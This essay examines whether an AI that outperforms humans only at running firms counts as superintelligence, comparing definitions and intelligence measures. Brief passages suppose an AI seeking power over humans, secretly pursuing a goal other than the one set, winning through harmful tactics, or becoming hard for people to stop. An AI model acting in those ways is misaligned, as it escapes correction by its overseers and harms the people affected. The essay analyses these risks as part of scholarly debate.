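# Whether an AI that outperforms humans at business or strategy, but not at everything, counts as superintelligence

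## What the question asks and the terms it uses

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines the term as an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest, and this is the definition writers on AI cite most. So far, AI systems have overtaken people at some tasks while lagging at others. It is unclear what to call a system that outperforms every human at something as consequential as running companies or devising strategy but is ordinary at most other things. The disagreement is partly about the word, but it is also about which abilities give a machine influence over people, and that would remain in dispute even if everyone agreed on the word.

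### The business-only system

The *business-only system* is a hypothetical AI that founds and runs firms better than any human chief executive or management team. If it and the best team anyone could recruit each ran a firm for ten years, starting with the same capital, in the same market and under the same laws, the system's firm would usually end up worth more. This would be true whoever led the other firm, and whether the business was shipping, retailing or software. The contest lasts ten years so that luck or speed alone is unlikely to decide it. A trading program can beat every human over a few milliseconds, and a lucky founder can beat everyone for a year or two.

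Running a firm covers choosing markets, raising money, setting prices, hiring, negotiating and anticipating rivals. In most other work the system performs at or below the level of an average person. It cannot produce new mathematics or chemistry, it would make a poor doctor, and it writes mediocre software, so it cannot improve its own code. The definition does allow it the ordinary skills that business depends on, such as language for negotiating and arithmetic for setting prices. When the firm needs a chemist, the system hires one, as human chief executives do.

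The system comes in two versions that are equally skilled at business. The adviser only makes recommendations, and a human board decides what to do with them. The operator holds the bank accounts, signs the contracts and directs the staff.

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) describes a small model economy in which a worker can do badly on every separate test and still make a firm more productive. The economy has six coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, six writers, who score 1 at coding and 9 at writing, and two coordinators, who score 1 at both. Everyone also has a coordination score, 0.75 for the specialists and 0.97 for the coordinators, which affects how well output per person holds up as a firm grows. If *c* is the average coordination score in a firm, its most productive size is 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1. Three coders and three writers have a *c* of 0.75, so the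 best size for their firm is six. Adding one coordinator raises the average to about 0.78 and the best size to seven. Two such firms of seven produce 182.0 units in total, compared with 165.3 for two firms of six without coordinators, and each coordinator earns 2.41 instead of the 0.70 they would earn alone.

Above a coordination score of 1, a firm has no best size, and its output per worker keeps rising as it grows. Imas and colleagues call an AI above that score "supercooperative" if it still falls short of the best humans on at least one task, and reserve "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) for one that also beats every human at both tasks. Their supercooperative AI is the closest concept in economics to the business-only system, but the match is imperfect. The numbers are illustrative, and being good at coordination keeps a team working together but doesn't include knowing which market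 to enter or how to outmanoeuvre a competitor.

### Narrow and general AI

A narrow system handles a fixed set of tasks within one field, perhaps extremely well, while a general system handles many kinds of task. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) use Deep Blue, the chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as their example of a narrow system. They point out that no chess program could find its way to city hall, and that a self-driving car could not make a legal chess move even with a board in full view of its camera. Developers have since turned to broader systems, a trend that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls clear.

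Generality comes in degrees. Chilson and Schwitzgebel take it to be the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, and they deny that any sharp line separates the narrow from the general. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, admit in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* that there is no mature formal theory of generality yet. A machine could in principle be broad but mediocre at everything it does, so "general" does not mean "as good as a human". People confuse the two because humans are the only known organism with this breadth of ability, according to *General intelligence*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's wiki.

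The business-only system doesn't fit either label well. A firm faces lawsuits, strikes, shortages and unhappy investors, so a system that guides one through ten years of such problems has far more range than a chess engine. But it excels at far fewer kinds of work than an ordinary adult can do competently.

### A scale for one domain

Breadth leaves open how good a system is at any given thing. Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, an entry for the online reference work Arbital last updated in 2016, distinguishes five levels of performance within a single domain:

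- Subhuman: worse than most humans.
- Par-human: about as good as most humans, better in some places and worse in others.
- Weakly superhuman: better than all humans most of the time, and better than most humans all of the time.
- Strongly superhuman: better than all humans by a significant margin.
- Optimal: no better performance is possible.

A pocket calculator is strongly superhuman at arithmetic if speed counts. Computers can do sums billions of times faster than people, according to *Relative ability*, a related wiki entry. If only the answer counts, the calculator is optimal, at least within the digits it can display. But optimal performance need not be superhuman. With a little practice, a person can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and no machine can do better than that.

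Chess programs moved up most of the scale in forty years. According to *Relative ability*, in 1966 they could do nothing that a human master could not, by 1991 a home computer was a fair match for a strong amateur, and by 2006 the machine always won. By about 2016, human advice had stopped improving its play. Elo ratings measure the present gap and can be used to calculate the expected result of a game. *Superhuman isn't well specified* gives ratings of 1500 for the average serious player, 2837 for the best human and about 3700 for the best engines. The 863-point gap between the best human and the best engines gives the human an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(863/400)), or roughly 0.7 points from a hundred games. A modern engine is therefore strongly superhuman, but nobody knows whether it is anywhere near optimal, because nobody has solved chess.

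Few domains are as clear-cut as chess. The same essay contrasts it with CheXNet, a 2017 program for detecting pneumonia, which did better than three of the four radiologists in its test. That makes it better at the task than nearly everyone alive, since hardly anyone is a radiologist, but worse than at least one expert. "Superhuman" therefore has to be defined relative to a comparison group, which could be the median person, the best individual, the best team or a large organisation. The choice can greatly raise or lower the standard. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) measures superintelligence against tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years.

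The business-only system is compared with the best human management team and the firm that team can build in the time available. Cost complicates many claims of superhuman performance, but here the result already accounts for it, because a firm that spends more on computing than it earns loses the contest. The system is by definition at least weakly superhuman at business. Whether it could be strongly superhuman depends on how much better a firm can be than the best human firms, and people disagree about that.

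### Uneven ability in present systems

A current language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, has no single place on the scale, a pattern researchers call a "jagged frontier". *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) traces the phrase to a study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which help from AI improved people's work on some types of task and worsened it on others. The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the term "savant" for systems that combine superhuman skill in some areas with marked deficits elsewhere. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who discuss the idea at length, expect AI to keep developing unevenly. The business-only system would be an extreme case of a savant system.

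Events in November 2026 turned this question into a public argument about the word "superintelligence". On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's model, Claude, to find a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers unproved since 1859. The proof runs to 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians verified it with several checkers the next day. Alpöge had already won a leading prize for young mathematicians, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, so the proof is poor evidence of what Claude could do alone.

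Elon Musk said that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered that no car could yet drive itself everywhere, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in twenty hours of practice. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) also quotes users who objected that driverless cars already carry paying passengers. Musk and LeCun could agree on what AI can do in mathematics and driving and still disagree about whether to call it superintelligence, because Musk was judging AI by its best performance and LeCun by what it still can't do.

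AI ability is also uneven within mathematics. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) argued in August that models could not yet be better than all humans at every aspect of the subject, because, given their speed, they would then have produced a flood of results. That argument has already weakened, since Genewein and colleagues now list hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch among the things AI systems have produced.

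On some measures, present AI systems are weak in roughly the abilities a manager needs. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated the abilities of several systems along eight dimensions. Planning and instrumental reasoning (roughly, matching means to ends) were among the weakest, while language, memory for facts and social cognition were among the strongest. In late November the commentator Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, described OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what the user wanted done. This is one reviewer's judgement, though he reports that most user feedback was also negative.

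Part of the reason may be that a computer can check a proof immediately, while a decision to enter a market may take years to prove right or wrong. The business-only system has the opposite profile, since it is strong at tasks whose results take a long time to appear and weak at tasks whose results are easy to test. Nobody has built such a system, and it is uncertain how much its weaknesses in other areas would affect its business work. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) predicts that a system that cannot plan will struggle with long tasks and that one with little social understanding will handle people badly, but notes that researchers still have to establish how a weakness in one faculty affects practical work.

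### The word, the danger and the off switch

Arguments about such systems often conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether the word "superintelligence" applies, whether the system is dangerous, and whether people could stop it.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes a detailed case for danger without relying on the term "superintelligence". His condition of "advanced capability" requires only that a system outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world. His examples include business, political and military strategy, scientific research, engineering and persuasion. The business-only system would very likely meet this condition, whether or not it counts as superintelligence.

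Such a system would not necessarily be dangerous. Carlsmith also requires that it make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and that it represent with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining and keeping power over humans. A system with all these properties satisfies only the first of his six premises. Others concern the incentives to deploy such systems and the difficulty of building ones that do not seek power in unintended ways. In 2021 he put the chance that all six premises would hold by 2070 at about 5%, a figure he described as highly unstable. A year later he put it at more than 10%.

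Yudkowsky likewise expects most problems of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, to appear below the level of full superintelligence. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), which he wrote with Soares, goes further and calls superintelligence "plausibly overkill" for causing human extinction. One can reject that claim about danger and still accept their use of the word "superintelligence".

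Whether people could stop a system depends on other facts, such as where it runs, how many copies exist, who controls its money and what its users would lose by switching it off. Some free chess engines are on so many computers that nobody could now delete every copy, though nobody needs to. An operator version of the business-only system might do serious damage in a month and then lose everything when its bank froze its accounts. *Loss of control* means that humans can no longer correct, restrain or stop an AI system, whatever its range of abilities.

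The test case has two versions, an adviser and an operator. Giving the adviser the operator's powers would not make it more skilled, so it should not change whether the word "superintelligence" applies. It would change how much harm the system can do unaided and how hard it is to stop, though both would change less if the board already follows every recommendation.

### Four positions

Bostrom's definition supports the view that superintelligence must be broad, so a system confined to business does not qualify, however well its firms do. Others hold that a system can be superintelligent in one field, and they would call the business-only system a domain-specific superintelligence. A third group holds that strategic ability, meaning skill at getting results over months or years with or against other people, is what matters, whatever the system is called. Sceptics of the premise argue that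 an AI could not outdo the best humans at strategy by much, because chance, missing information and rivals' reactions limit what any planner can achieve.

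## Why intelligence is measured by goals achieved and not by speed or memory

In all four positions, whether a system is superintelligent depends on the results it gets. Fast calculation and perfect memory aren't enough, since computers have beaten people at both for decades without outdoing them at much else. For example, payroll software that can add up ten years of wages in an instant can't work out whom a company should hire.

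Some intelligence tests for people include memory and arithmetic exercises. Legg and Hutter (2007) observe in *Universal Intelligence* that these exercises are trivial for a machine and so reveal little about its intelligence. Stored knowledge is also a poor measure. They quote a 1921 definition that equates intelligence with knowledge and the capacity for it, and ask whether a library would then be intelligent. In their view, information counts toward intelligence only if an agent can use it for some purpose.

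Speed and memory are therefore means, and people don't normally judge intelligence by the means. Legg and Hutter argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would think it more intelligent than the human just for doing so with a smaller brain. A superior intellect stands out for its *goal achievement*, which is how reliably it brings about the outcomes it aims at across different kinds of situation.

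Legg and Hutter arrive at the same idea by comparing ten earlier definitions of human intelligence. Most of these describe someone who deals with an outside world, succeeds or fails at something, and meets unforeseeable circumstances. Legg and Hutter condense them into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, whether a person, an animal or a program, and an environment is any situation or task it might face.

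A single success proves little, because luck can produce it. In an example from Legg and Hutter, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who answers yes keeps the note, and one who answers no loses it. After twelve rounds any sensible player says yes, but in the thirteenth round the questioner will shoot a player who says yes. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence lies in choosing the actions most likely to succeed given what one knows, so they measure expected success. The ten-year contest also allows for luck, since the business-only system has to win *usually* rather than every time.

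### Prediction and steering

In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares divide the work of intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering events towards an outcome. In their account, anything that does both is intelligent. They compare the word "intelligence" with "engine", which covers rocket engines and hamster wheels because of what they do, though they have little in common inside.

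Predictions can be graded objectively by the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Using the probability itself as the score would reward overconfidence. Suppose a manager thinks a product has an 80% chance of selling out. If she says 80%, she averages 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 points, but if she exaggerates and says 100%, she averages 0.8. Logarithmic scoring removes the incentive to exaggerate, because she would lose infinitely many points if she had given the actual outcome no chance. As forecasters improve, their predictions become more alike, because they are all predicting the same reality.

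Steering has no fixed target, since two equally skilled generals may want opposite outcomes. Nobody can judge how well a general steers without knowing which outcome he wants. The contest makes the firm's value the goal for the business-only system. If the operator version secretly had another goal, such as keeping all its staff employed, a low valuation would not show that it was a poor strategist.

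Prediction and steering can each be narrow. Yudkowsky and Soares give the stock market as an example of narrow prediction, since it forecasts short-term share prices better than nearly any individual. Their example of narrow steering is Stockfish, a chess program that forces checkmate whatever a human opponent tries. An AI that outperforms humans only at business needs both abilities over a much wider field, because it has to predict what customers and rivals will do and guide the firm accordingly.

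They also argue that a superhuman predictor would have to do some steering. Good predictions often require experiments, and experiments require planning. The adviser version of the business-only system can't sign a contract, but it has to plan what to find out, and its recommendations steer the firm whenever the board follows them.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter turn their one-sentence definition into a formula:

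Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its score.
- μ is one environment, including the goal to pursue in it.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

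The agent's score is the sum of its expected rewards in all environments, each weighted by 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the number of bits needed to describe environment μ. Each extra bit halves the weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 30 bits has a weight of less than a billionth.

Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence gives more weight to simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The expression 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but gives 58 as the fifth. Intelligence tests count only the simpler answer as correct, and the weights are meant to reward agents that reason in the same way. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025)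 supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for Legg and Hutter's formula.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that this makes a practical test hard to build. Researchers can still compare some agents by reasoning about them. Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which is one environment with a small weight. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that records the rewards that followed each action, picks the most promising action nine times out of ten and otherwise acts at random. That program ranks higher because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment.

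The business-only system would probably score higher than Deep Blue, but its business ability would add little to that score. A market full of customers, rivals and regulators takes an enormous program to describe, so its weight in the score is close to zero. Nearly all of the system's score would come from very simple environments, in which it may be no better than an average person. Genewein and colleagues, who loosely base their account of superintelligence on the measure, mention the option of restricting it to tasks of current or future human interest. That would give business far more weight, but someone would have to decide how much.

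### How the weights decide the verdict

An invented example shows how much depends on that decision. Suppose there are only two kinds of task, business and everything else. The business-only system scores 0.95 in business and 0.1 elsewhere, while a human scores 0.5 in both. If business has weight *w*, the system's total is 0.95*w* + 0.1(1 − *w*), or 0.1 + 0.85*w*. The human's total is 0.5 whatever the weight.

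| Weight of business | Business-only system | Human | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.50 | Human |
| 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Neither |
| 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.50 | System |

Two people could agree about everything the system can do and still disagree about whether it ranks above an ordinary person. One who thinks business makes up a fifth of what matters would rank it well below, while one who puts the share at three-fifths would rank it above. Greater skill at business would barely affect the dispute, since even a perfect business score of 1 would lower the break-even weight, the share at which the system and the person rank equally, only from 0.47 to 0.44.

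Hiring could make a bigger difference. The score of 0.1 measures what the system can do unaided, but goal achievement includes goals reached through other people. If hiring chemists, doctors and programmers raised the operator version's score outside business to 0.4, the break-even weight would fall to about 0.18. A human with the same money could hire them too, so a fair comparison would give both the same budget. The system's advantage would then lie in how well it chose and managed its staff.

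The full measure also depends on a choice of weights. K measures the length of a program, which depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer the program is written for. Legg and Hutter accepted that changing the machine could alter how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how large the effect can be. In one example, an agent's first action leads to either full reward forever or no reward forever. If this environment gets 99.9% of the total weight, every agent scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first action. Other contrived choices can bring a policy of doing nothing close to the top score, or bring AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on the original machine, close to the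 bottom.

Leike and Hutter call the machines they built for such purposes unnatural, though they knew of no successful way to identify a natural one. A defender of the measure can reasonably dismiss weights that favour doing nothing. The toy example is harder to dismiss, because weights of 0.2 and 0.6 for business are both sensible.

### Speed, copies and quality

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom suggests that a mind running ten thousand times faster than a human brain could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as humans are smarter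 than other animals.

This raises an objection to treating speed as a mere means, since a machine that could do a year's thinking in an hour would surely get its way more often. Genewein and colleagues list advantages of digital systems that grow with computing power:

- They can take in and put out information faster.
- They can think faster.
- They can hold far more in working memory.
- They can move from one computer to another.
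- They can make perfect copies of themselves, including everything they have learned.
- Their copies can share experience directly.

According to the paper, if millions or billions of human-level systems each ran many times faster than now, it would be hard to deny that together they were superintelligent, even though each was no smarter than a person.

Legg and Hutter define intelligence by the goals an agent achieves, so it does not matter whether the agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or an enormous table of precomputed answers. Speed and copying count to the extent that they help the agent achieve its goals, and how much they help varies from task to task.

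Adding computing power often helps very little. A chess position offers around 35 legal moves, so a program that checked every line of play would need about 35 times as much computing to look one move further ahead. A machine a thousand times faster could search barely two moves further, one for each player. Genewein and colleagues point out that the major advances came from more efficient search, which avoids most of the useless lines.

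Business involves delays that no computer can remove. According to the same paper, superintelligence is limited partly because the physical world runs in real time and building things takes time. The business-only system might read every contract in an industry in a few hours, but it would still have to wait months to learn whether customers came back. Legg and Hutter note that a system can eventually solve a problem without much intelligence by trying a vast number of solutions. A fast computer can do this in minutes if it can check each attempt itself, but a firm that tries a thousand strategies has to pay for all of them.

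Copying an AI helps more with management than with skills the AI lacks. One system could run a thousand firms at once, and Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, reducing the need for layers of management. But a thousand copies of an AI that is poor at chemistry may still do poor chemistry. According to the paper, it is still an open question how much groups of identical models can gain from working together as human specialists do.

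Measuring intelligence by results works largely the same whether or not a machine thinks differently from people. A machine with more speed, memory and copies may perform the same mental operations as a person, with no higher kind of thinking for it to reach. That would be a reason to doubt quality superintelligence, but a company that loses its customers to the business-only system is no better off because the system reasons much as its own managers do. The kind of reasoning matters more for whether people could understand the system. If it is familiar, humans with enough time could follow the system's plans, though perhaps not before it had carried them out.

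### Learning new skills

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, offers a rival measure. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its starting knowledge, its experience, and how far it has to generalise beyond that experience. He treats skill as only the output of intelligence, because a system with unlimited practice or built-in knowledge could become highly skilled at any number of tasks and still be helpless when faced with a new one.

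By Chollet's measure, winning the ten-year contest would not show that the business-only system is intelligent. Two systems might run firms equally well, even though one learned from the records of every company in history and a billion simulated firms, while the other had only twenty years of practice, like a human executive. If both started with the same built-in knowledge, the measure would rate the second far higher. One could compare either system with a human manager by putting each in charge of a kind of business new to both, under an unfamiliar legal code, and measuring how much experience each needed to become competent.

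Legg and Hutter also value this flexibility. They remark that if someone had changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still have been a formidable player, but Deep Blue would have been useless without human help. The definition of the business-only system doesn't specify how well it would cope with such a change, or whether it could learn chemistry. If it stayed a poor chemist after any amount of teaching, it would score low on Chollet's measure over a broad range of tasks, however well it ran firms.

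*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. A fully trained system that no longer learns is an awkward case for defining intelligence as efficient learning. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026), which uses a related measure based on the energy a system spends on learning, assigns such a system zero efficiency while it isn't learning, but not zero intelligence.

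*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that definitions based on performance may be so loose that existing systems trivially meet them, and that Chollet's may capture only skill at one class of abstract puzzle. His ARC-AGI tests use puzzles of this kind, which he designed to be easy for people and hard to solve by memory or brute force.

The two approaches overlap, because agents that learn quickly from what they observe also get higher Legg-Hutter scores. They differ when an agent already knows what to do. A company competing with the business-only system has no reason to care how the system got its skill. An investor might, because how it learned affects how it would cope with a war or a new technology for which past records offer little guidance.

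### Whether intelligence is a single quantity

Some critics deny that intelligence is a quantity. An essay in the newsletter Notes from the Circus draws on the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued in 1997 that an attribute is a quantity only if larger amounts are made up of smaller ones, as lengths are. IQ scores do not meet this condition. They give a person's position relative to the average, so someone who scores 140 does not have twice the intelligence of someone who scores 70. The essay compares IQ scores with the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, on which corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

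In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that children who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he inferred a common factor, which psychologists call *g*. The pattern has held up for more than a century. But in 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues showed that it could also arise without a common factor, if separate abilities helped one another to develop.

People who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others. Whatever explains this pattern, it need not hold for machines, because their makers can train one ability and neglect the rest. A system that excels only at business would not fit the pattern at all. It would still be superhuman at business by definition, but calling it more intelligent than a human overall requires a way to weigh business against every other ability.

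### Profit as a stand-in for goals achieved

Money seems to offer a way to compare very different achievements, since buyers put prices on them. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to documents reported by the news site The Information and recounted in Notes from the Circus, OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft, one of its main investors, treated AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. The definition had a commercial purpose, because reaching AGI would have limited Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's later technology. In October 2025 the two companies announced new terms that require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

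Profit has some advantages as a measure of intelligence. A system can't memorise the answers, as it might with a published test, and a firm that stays profitable for years has to get many different things right. But profit also depends on what people want. The same essay gives the example of a translator, who does not become less intelligent when machine translation drives down her rates. A fixed profit target is an especially poor measure. OpenAI could make $100 billion by earning $200 from each of 500 million customers, with a product that was merely useful and cheap to run. The business-only system, however capable, would never come close to that sum if its owners put it in charge of one small-town bakery.

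A second essay in Notes from the Circus imagines a system that is exceptionally good at selling people things they do not need. Its sales would not show that the customers were better off or that the system understood what it was doing. Neither point is an objection to measuring intelligence by goals achieved, since bad goals can also take skill to reach, and Legg and Hutter care about understanding only where it affects performance. The example does give reasons not to treat profit as a measure of benefit, and OpenAI's charter keeps its definition of AGI separate from its mission to benefit humanity.

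The ten-year contest avoids the worst of these problems because both firms start on equal terms, but it can't fully separate ability from ruthlessness. A system might win partly by doing legal but harmful things that a human team would refuse to do, and its firm's value would not show how much of the lead came from that.

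## The view that superintelligence must be broad

The best-known definitions of superintelligence exclude a system that outperforms humans only at business, because the people who wrote them wanted a word for a machine that outperforms humans in general. On this view, a machine that is better than every chief executive but would make a poor doctor needs a narrower description.

### From Good to Google DeepMind

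The mathematician I. J. Good gave the earliest of these definitions in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". In his best-known argument, he reasoned that since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. He expected this "intelligence explosion" to leave human intelligence far behind. The argument depends on the word "all", because a machine that surpassed people at everything except designing machines would not set off the explosion. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

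Bostrom loosened Good's "all" to "virtually all domains of interest". He also described superintelligences as greatly outperforming "the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains". Wilks (2019), a computer scientist critical of Bostrom's warnings, notes that Bostrom conceded this version was vague. Wilks also explains that it has to mention many domains because computers have long outperformed people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess. A chess program fails Bostrom's definition because it is better than people only at chess. If one domain were enough, pocket calculators would already count as superintelligent, and the word would be no use for describing anything new.

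Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind took the same view in June 2026, defining artificial superintelligence as a general intelligence with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. They exclude two of their company's most famous programs: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold is the closer parallel to the business-only system, because it is excluded even though protein shapes matter a great deal to medicine.

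They also say that a system that only matched human experts, but did so across a broad set of tasks, would arguably be a form of superintelligence. The likely reason is that nobody is an expert in law, surgery, chemistry and engineering at once, so such a system could do what no single person can. The business-only system beats experts in one field but lacks this breadth, so by this standard it has a weaker claim to be called superintelligence.

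### What breadth is meant to secure

One purpose of requiring breadth is to exclude systems over which humans still have a usable advantage. On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares assume that neither individuals nor real-world groups could compete with a superintelligent AI in any practically important domain. People could compete with the business-only system in most of them. It could hire chemists, but its chemistry would be only as good as the best chemists it could recruit. If a rival's laboratory found a better battery, the system could buy the patent or the rival, but it couldn't design a better battery itself. A dishonest supplier might sell it a process that doesn't work. The system might notice the supplier behaving oddly, but it would need to pay someone else to find the fault in the chemistry.

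By definition, the system usually wins the ten-year contest despite these handicaps. They would matter more in a contest to develop a vaccine or win a war.

Supporters of this view also treat breadth as evidence that a system can handle new situations. In 1900 nobody could have put software engineering on a list of important domains. A machine that surpasses people in nearly every existing field probably has some ability that would carry over to fields that don't exist yet, whereas success in one field may come from methods that work only there. The business-only system has successfully handled strikes, lawsuits and price wars, but that is weak evidence of how it would handle an epidemic. Still, breadth doesn't guarantee adaptability. Chollet's objection to measuring skill applies here too, because a system might have practised every existing field and still be helpless in a new one.

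Good wanted the machine to be broad so that it could improve AI. The business-only system writes mediocre software, but it could run an AI company. Suppose its management made the company's human researchers 50% more productive, so that they finished three years' work in two. The speedup would stay at 50%, because better AI designs wouldn't by themselves make the system a better manager. Good's intelligence explosion requires each generation of machines to be better at design than the last. If the researchers did build a machine that could keep this going, that machine would be the ultraintelligent one, not the business-only system.

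### Which humans the system has to beat

Good compares his machine with every individual in every intellectual activity. It has to beat the best chess player at chess and reason about physics better than the best physicist. This standard combines the abilities of many people, since nobody is the best at more than a few things.

Yudkowsky and Soares set a lower standard for what they call "smarter-than-human" AI. It must be clearly better overall than the smartest individuals at solving problems and working out what is true, but top humans may still do better at a few tasks. If this means beating one brilliant person across many fields, it is far easier than Good's test, because even a brilliant person has time to master only a few. But they also speak of beating the most competent humans at all sorts of difficult tasks, which is closer to Good's test. They reserve "superintelligent" for an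 AI that far exceeds human intelligence and that no real-world group could rival.

*From AGI to ASI* uses a much stronger comparison group of tens of thousands of hypothetical experts. Genewein and colleagues compare its size to that of an entire research field or a large corporation. The experts have ten years to work on one problem, but only with the technology and knowledge available in 2010. A group of 20,000 would put in 200,000 years of work, and a superintelligence has to beat it reliably in a year or less.

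Limiting the experts to 2010 technology keeps the standard fixed. People with better tools can do more, so a machine that beat every human group today might not beat a better-equipped group in 2040. In the extreme case, the experts could build a superintelligence to solve the problem for them, and then nothing could ever count as better than humans. Experts with 2010 technology could not do that in ten years. Bostrom's phrase "best current human minds" likewise ties the comparison to people as they are now.

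The business-only system might fail this test even at business. By definition it usually beats the best human team over ten years, but *From AGI to ASI* requires the same result about ten times faster, and customers, courts and construction would not move any faster. On the other hand, its human rivals would have to run a retailer or a software company with the technology of 2010. The system's definition doesn't settle which effect would be larger.

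| Definition | Humans to beat | Range required | Does the business-only system qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good: ultraintelligent machine | Every individual | All intellectual activities | No |
| Bostrom: superintelligence | Humans, including the best current minds | Virtually all domains of interest | No |
| Yudkowsky and Soares: smarter-than-human AI | The smartest individuals | A wide range of difficult tasks, with a few exceptions | No |
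| Yudkowsky and Soares: superintelligent AI | Individuals and real-world groups | Every practically important domain | No |
| Genewein and colleagues: artificial superintelligence | Tens of thousands of experts with ten years and 2010 technology | Virtually all tasks and domains | No, and perhaps not even within business |

These verdicts are the same whichever comparison group is used. The system is no better than an average person at most kinds of work, so it fails even against the weakest group in the table.

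### Public and legal texts

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter of October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for developing it and broad scientific consensus that this would be safe and controllable. More than 71,000 people have signed. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, they include five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time.

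The letter's call is a single sentence that doesn't define superintelligence. The definition is in an introductory paragraph, which says that many leading AI companies aim to build systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A system that outperforms humans only at business falls well outside that description, so a company that had built one could sign the letter and continue to sell it.

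The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* also requires breadth. The Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced this bill on 29 September 2025. It counts an AI as artificial superintelligence only if the AI has all of the following characteristics, or if someone could easily modify it to have them:

- It can operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
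- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It has the potential to modify or enhance its own functions independently, in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control.

The operator version of the business-only system works autonomously for years at a time. The adviser version could too, if giving it control of the bank accounts counts as an easy modification.

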